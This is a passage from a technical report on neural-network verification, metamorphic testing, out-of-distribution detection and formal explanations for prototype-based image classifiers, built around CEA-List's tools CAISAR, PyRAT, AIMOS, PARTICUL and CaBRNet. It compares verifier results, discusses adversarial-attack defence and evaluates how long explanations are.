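| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 counterexamples | 6 proved, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| maraboupy | 6 proved, 2 counterexamples, 2 timeouts | 4 counterexamples, 6 timeouts |
| Marabou | 6 proved, 1 counterexample, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | cannot read the new graphs |

With the properties stated in physical units, PyRAT never changed an answer, but it ran out of time on four properties that it had proved before. It had proved the tenth property in 13 seconds, and now it could not finish in about four minutes. The two versions express the same problem, so the loss comes entirely from the form of the graph. The loss also depends on the verifier, because nnenum took at most nine seconds on each of the seven properties where it didn't crash. PyRAT's settings may have contributed too. It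 left four properties undecided even in the usual form, although its best method decided nearly all the ACAS Xu properties in Lemesle and colleagues' tests.

The results for maraboupy are more worrying. It reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 in physical units, although it had proved all three in the usual form. It also reported a counterexample to property 10 in the usual form, which Marabou itself proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect rounding, since CAISAR writes its conditions with more digits than the networks use and maraboupy gave warnings about its arithmetic. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. A user with only one verifier would have had no reason to doubt the answer, which is a good argument for checking the same property with several.

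A second test used a support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits. Support vector machines are an older kind of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. CAISAR turned this one into a network that compares the image with the stored examples, chooses between the digits in each of the 45 possible pairs, and counts how often each digit is chosen. PyRAT then checked local robustness for ten images. It agreed with SAVer, a specialised tool, on all ten, finding eight robust and two not. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per image and SAVer about 45 milliseconds, but SAVer handles only robustness, and its development appears to have stopped.

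The verifiers did worst on properties that involve two networks. In one experiment, a slightly changed image passed through one network and then a second, and the property required the second network's classification to stay the same. PyRAT and nnenum found no answer within an hour. maraboupy rejected the property, but it had produced false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, so its answer is weak evidence. The other experiment tested whether two networks with five inputs each always give outputs within 0.125 of each other. Every verifier timed out.

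CAISAR's history shows the same delay between writing a property and proving it. According to *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*, earlier versions let users write properties of several networks but could not turn them into queries. Version 2.0 fixed that in June 2024, and the verifiers then became the obstacle. Cordeiro and colleagues are right that a poor language hides properties people need, since nobody improves a verifier for properties that nobody can express. But a better language doesn't reduce the need for faster verifiers, because the properties it adds are often harder to prove. Alberti and colleagues say they want verifier developers to target such properties. They also mention industrial uses of CAISAR, but the cases are not public.

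Choosing the right verifier might recover some of the lost time. In 2022 Girard-Satabin and colleagues wanted CAISAR to make that choice for the user, based on a record of past problems. Its developers were still working on this in 2025.

### Robustness over the whole input domain

Local robustness concerns one image at a time. Almost no useful network satisfies the obvious generalisation, that any two inputs within a small distance ε get the same answer. A network that gives different answers has a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

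Confidence-based robustness allows for this by excusing inputs near the boundary. With a threshold κ, it requires that

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and confidence(x) ≥ κ: class(x) = class(x′)

A network may then change its answer after a small disturbance only if it had low confidence in the original answer. Such a proof would cover future inputs, such as the next frame from a camera, as well as past ones, provided the network's confidence is high. As with local robustness, the proof would not show that the answer is correct.

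Alberti and colleagues named confidence-based properties as a goal for CAISAR. These properties are a form of global robustness, which was added in version 5.0, released on 19 December 2025. That version also lets users state properties over a whole input domain, according to OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), which now lists version 6.0 as well. Verification remains hard because the verifier must reason about two copies of the network over every permitted input, much as in the comparison of two networks on which every tool timed out. The usual measure of confidence also adds exponentials, which verifiers built for linear arithmetic have to approximate.

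### Taking the specification from a table or a simulator

These languages help people who already know what the network should do. When nobody can write that down directly, the right answers have to come from another source, such as the look-up table for ACAS Xu. In their work on the 8-bit versions, CEA-List and Airbus required the network's decisions to stay within those of the table. One can divide the inputs into small boxes, list the advisories that the table gives in each, and use a verifier to try to prove that the network never chooses any other. Together the boxes cover the table's whole range, which the ten hand-written properties do not. If the proof fails for some boxes, the designers can keep that part of the table and use it instead of the network.

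A camera has no such table. Girard-Satabin, Guillaume Charpiat, Chihani and Marc Schoenauer proposed a substitute in 2020 with CAMUS, which takes the specification from a simulator. A simulator is a function g that turns a description s of a scene, such as where the pedestrians stand, into an image. Unlike the set of images that show a pedestrian, the set S of descriptions that include one is easy to define. The property becomes

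for every s in S: N(g(s)) = "pedestrian"

The simulator becomes part of the formula, so a proof covers every image the simulator could generate from S. The researchers trained a small network on a toy version of a self-driving car's camera and proved that the network never missed the relevant information. Their program for translating networks into logical formulas later became part of CAISAR. The method is hard to scale because the verifier must analyse the simulator along with the network, and a realistic simulator is a very large program.

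Both methods depend on the table or simulator being right. A network that follows a bad table gives bad advice, and one that detects every simulated pedestrian may miss a real one in glare or rain. The CAMUS researchers point out that industry already uses simulators to train and test its networks. A company that accepts a million simulated tests already trusts the simulator, and a proof gives it stronger assurance under the same assumption. People can also inspect a table or a simulator piece by piece, which they cannot usefully do with a network's weights.

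This answer is stronger for the table than for the simulator. Without the network, the aircraft would use the table, so a network that makes only decisions the table allows inherits the table's faults but adds no decisions of its own. A car, however, drives on real roads, and a proof about simulated images cannot show how closely those images resemble them.

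## Testing networks, detecting attacks and explaining decisions

Testing can use real photographs, so it needs neither a simulator nor a mathematical description of a pedestrian. But someone usually has to supply the right answer for every test image. Metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used for decades, avoids much of that work. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the output is known, runs the network on both versions and compares the answers. A slight blur should not change the answer, while mirroring an encounter between two aircraft should change it from a left turn to a right turn.

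### Metamorphic tests with AIMOS

CEA-List's tool AIMOS automates this method. The user chooses the transformations and states how the output should respond. AIMOS then generates the tests and counts how often the output responds that way. It runs the network without analysing its inner workings, so it can test networks far too large for PyRAT. Slides from CEA (2023) list images, tables of data, time series and support vector machines among its targets.

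*AIMOS* (Lemesle, Varasse and colleagues, 2023) presents an industrial application of the tool. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two cases. In the first, the car maker Renault wanted to check rear-axle welds from photographs. AIMOS varied the photographs' focus and exposure, and the team ranked several models by how stable their answers were. Renault planned to add the tool to its quality control. CEA-List gives no error rates for the welds, so the case is evidence that AIMOS can rank models, but not that the best of them reliably finds bad welds.

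The second case, from Airbus, was a test of whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks gave mirrored advice for mirrored angles of approach. Forty-two networks were more than 95 per cent stable, and the other three were only 60 to 70 per cent stable. An average over all 45 would have been above 92 per cent and hidden the three less stable networks.

In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues broke down the results of an AIMOS symmetry test by advisory. The networks gave the expected mirrored answer more than 99 per cent of the time when the original advice was a right turn, about 95 per cent for a left turn, and 89.7 per cent for "clear of conflict". So about one time in ten, a network that gave "clear of conflict" for one encounter advised a turn in its mirror image. If the symmetry is required, at least one of those two answers is wrong, although the test cannot show which. Proving symmetry would require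 comparing two runs of a network over all inputs, and every verifier in CAISAR's experiments timed out on a similar comparison.

Metamorphic tests measure consistency, so a network that approves every weld passes every blur test. *TestifAI* (2026), another group's work on testing, uses a stricter score, the share of labelled inputs on which the model stays correct after a given change. This score would expose the network that approves every weld, but someone has to label the images. *TestifAI* then averages the scores over all its tests, which can hide a weakness, since nine scores of 100 per cent and one of 50 per cent average 95 per cent.

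The number of tests also limits what one can conclude from them. If 1,000 randomly chosen tests produce no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided the tests resemble real use. This figure does not apply to attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

CAISAR can run AIMOS alongside the verifiers, and a user could mistake an AIMOS test result for a proof. In the source code that CEA (2023) published, CAISAR returns "Valid" if the AIMOS score reaches a threshold set by the user. With a threshold of 95 per cent, CAISAR can return "Valid" for a network that failed one test in twenty.

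### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A deployed network will also receive images unlike any its developers tested. PARTICUL offers a way to detect them by checking whether an image contains the parts typical of its predicted class.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022), in *PARTICUL*, trained part detectors on two public image collections, one of 200 bird species and one of car models, without labels for parts such as beaks or wheels. An ordinary image network first turns each picture into a grid of vectors, each describing one region. A detector is a pattern that PARTICUL compares with every vector, and its score is the strongest match. Training pushes each detector to respond strongly at one place in every picture and discourages different detectors from responding at the same place, so they learn features that recur across the collection. The detectors highlighted parts consistently, and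 classifiers built from them offered a compromise between the transparency of prototype-based networks and the accuracy of opaque ones.

PARTICUL converts each detector's score into a measure of confidence by fitting a normal distribution to that detector's scores on familiar images. The confidence for a new image is the share of the distribution below its score. Suppose a wheel detector's scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 then gives a confidence of 0.5, and a score of 6 gives about 0.02, a sign that the wheel is missing or hidden.

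*Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration with Thales, extended this into a warning system called CODE. It learns separate detectors for each class. When the classifier labels an image "car", CODE averages the confidence of the car detectors only, and a low average suggests that the image is unlike the training data. CODE can also show training images in which the same parts appear, so an operator can see what the detectors recognise. It doesn't require the classifier to be retrained. Its developers tune it on the training data alone, which is an advantage because nobody can collect examples of every strange image in advance.

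The researchers also proposed a benchmark that distorts familiar images by known amounts, so they can compare a detector's confidence with the degree of distortion. The usual tests only measure how well a detector separates one collection of images from another.

CODE's weak point is that it relies on the classifier's answer. *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023), an earlier account of the method, acknowledges this. If the classifier mistakes a familiar bird for a car, CODE looks for car parts and may report the image as unfamiliar. The operator would probably want a warning then too. But if the classifier mistakes a bus for a car, the car detectors may find wheels and windows and raise no alarm.

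### Using both tools against attacks

On 20 October 2025 CEA-List announced that it had combined PyRAT and PARTICUL to protect image classifiers from adversarial attacks. ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge* gives the example of a slightly altered picture that makes a system mistake a civilian vehicle for a hostile one. CEA-List had won the French defence ministry's challenge with the two tools in April 2025.

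CEA-List's *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems* uses PyRAT for small, bounded changes that people cannot see, and PARTICUL for a wider range of attacks, which it covers less rigorously. For example, an attacker can place a patch of adversarial pixels beside an object. The patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof of local robustness, which covers only small changes, does not apply to it, but the patch may disturb PARTICUL's part detectors. CEA-List proposes using the tools at the end of training and during monitoring, and retraining the network if they find it vulnerable.

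A robustness proof can in principle show that a small change by an attacker has not affected the network's answer to a live image. Suppose PyRAT proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the image it has just received. If an attacker made that image by changing a genuine one by at most ε, the genuine image is also within ε of the received one and would have received the same answer.

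When the proof fails, however, the image may be an attack or just hard to verify. PyRAT could prove robustness for only about a third of the CIFAR-100 images, so a monitor that flagged the rest would flag about two-thirds of ordinary images. It would also take up to 100 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle. Proofs are better suited to measuring a network's weaknesses before it goes into use.

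There is little evidence that PARTICUL's half of the defence works. CEA-List writes that the tool performs better on attacks that show up in its detectors, which is nearly true by definition, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, which determine whether a monitor is usable. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images raises about 110 false alarms for each attack it catches. An attacker who knows how the detectors work may also be able to design a patch that evades them.

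### When the highlighted patch is wrong

An alarm doesn't show why the network gave its answer. Prototype-based networks decide by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images, and these comparisons serve as the explanation. ProtoPNet was the original design.

1. It turns the image into a grid of vectors, often 7 by 7.
2. It measures how close each vector is to each prototype. A prototype is a vector taken from a training image and typical of one class, such as the beak of a particular penguin.
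3. For each prototype it keeps the best match found anywhere in the image, called the activation.
4. It gives each class a score by adding up the activations with learned weights, and picks the class with the highest score.

The user sees the prototypes with the highest activations next to the matching regions of the new image. The explanation depends on those regions being accurate, and CEA-List researchers tested them in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Both enlarge the grid to the size of the image and highlight the area under the best match. But each vector depends on a much larger area than the square beneath it, because the earlier layers mix neighbouring regions.

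The researchers used a deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the similarity falls. The drop should be sharp if the network relied on those pixels. SmoothGrad and PRP, two methods that trace a result back through the network to individual pixels, found more faithful patches than the built-in method. The researchers also used outlines of the birds to measure how much of each patch lay on the animal. The built-in patches could fall on the background even when the network was using the bird, giving the false impression that it was biased towards branches or sky. An engineer might then reject a sound network because the patches were misleading.

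Comparing such designs was difficult because each team published its own code. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, put the designs in a common framework so that researchers can train and measure them in the same way. The institute's later work on formal explanations uses CaBRNet.

### Explanations that guarantee the decision

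Even a correctly drawn patch may be too little to account for the decision. An abductive explanation is a set of features that, once fixed, guarantees it. For an image v and a set E of its features:

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then class(x) = class(v)

Most research in this field treats pixels as the features. The explanation then tends to be a scatter of dots, and finding it requires many calls to a verifier or similar solver. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways other groups have made such explanations smaller or more readable. VeriX lets pixels outside the explanation change only by a limited amount. The smaller that amount, the fewer pixels have to be fixed, and if the network is locally robust to changes of that size, the explanation is empty. The second approach combines pixels into larger segments of the image, which people can recognise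 more easily. A third method uses both approaches.

CEA-List's researchers moved the guarantee from pixels to prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an invented example with two classes, emperor and royal penguins, and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
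| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. The strongest activation, the royal beak at 8, is not a sufficient explanation for the answer "royal", though ProtoPNet might give it as the only one. If the two emperor features had scored 6 and 7, the beak would still have been the strongest match, but the answer would have been "emperor", by 137 to 115.

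Adding the next strongest prototype, the neck patch at 3, is enough. Every prototype left out must now have a value between 0 and 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the black back reach 3 and the royal crest drops to 0. The scores are then 95 for royal and 81 for emperor, so the decision is certain. The second item in the explanation is an emperor feature, included because its low value limits the values of the prototypes left out. The guarantee is easy to check, but a user who expected a list of reasons for "royal" might find the explanation odd.

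This method adds prototypes in order of activation until no other class can win. Two further methods use geometry. If a vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the vector must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. Several known distances confine the vector to the intersection of spheres, which the algorithm encloses in a smaller sphere. It adds pairs of a vector and a prototype until the decision is certain, then removes every unnecessary pair. None of the methods requires an external solver.

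### How long the explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. The simplest method needed 41 prototypes on average for CIFAR-10, 239 for the 200 bird species, and 897 of about 1,000 for CIFAR-100. Only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten. The sphere method exceeded its two-day time limit on the four collections with more detailed images.

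The researchers conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's explanations, which show a fixed number of prototypes such as ten, are misleading for these models. The average lengths don't establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average, and the average for correctly classified cars was only 12.3. The method also allows every combination of activations within its bounds, including some that perhaps no real image produces. Ten prototypes might therefore be enough even when the method cannot guarantee a decision from them, just as PyRAT can fail to prove a property that holds.

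Wrong answers needed longer explanations. On the car photographs, explanations averaged 12 prototypes for correct answers and 141 for wrong ones. For misclassified birds, the method based on distances between prototypes needed all 98,000 pairs, so it did not identify any as more relevant than the rest. The researchers suggest that a long explanation could therefore serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable.

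The 2026 paper extends the method to networks that measure similarity differently, and its results suggest that long explanations are partly a matter of design. These are the averages for the simplest method on the bird photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 s |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 s |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 s |
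| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 s |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 s |

PIP-Net needed about a seventeenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and was only 1.2 points less accurate. Most weights in its final step are zero and none is negative, so few prototypes can affect any one class. TesNet was the most accurate of the five networks and still needed fewer than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. The networks also differ in their total number of prototypes, which affects the comparison, and the number needed varies widely from image to image. The geometric methods remained slow. The sphere method averaged about 41 minutes per image on ProtoPNet, and both geometric methods ran out of time on TesNet and the Gaussian network.

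### Whether people can understand them

The 2025 paper acknowledges that explanations with thousands of elements are arguably too big for people to interpret or act on. Eighteen prototypes are a more reasonable number, but they may still be hard to understand, because the guarantee concerns distances between the network's internal vectors, and two image parts that are close by that measure may look unrelated to a person. The sanity checks also showed that the display can highlight the wrong pixels, which misleads the reader even when the explanation is logically correct.

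Pixel-based methods such as VeriX instead give guarantees about the picture itself, so the reader can see exactly which pixels have to stay fixed, but not what those pixels mean to the network. Explaining a decision with prototypes resembles the way people justify a classification, by pointing to a beak or a crest. The 2025 paper cites a user study by other researchers in which people could interpret prototypes, but that study did not test these formal explanations.

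The claim that these explanations suit people better than pixels is reasonable but untested, since neither of the two papers by Soria and colleagues includes an experiment with users. A direct test would compare how well people predict the network's answers on new images after seeing either these explanations or only ProtoPNet's usual ten prototypes.
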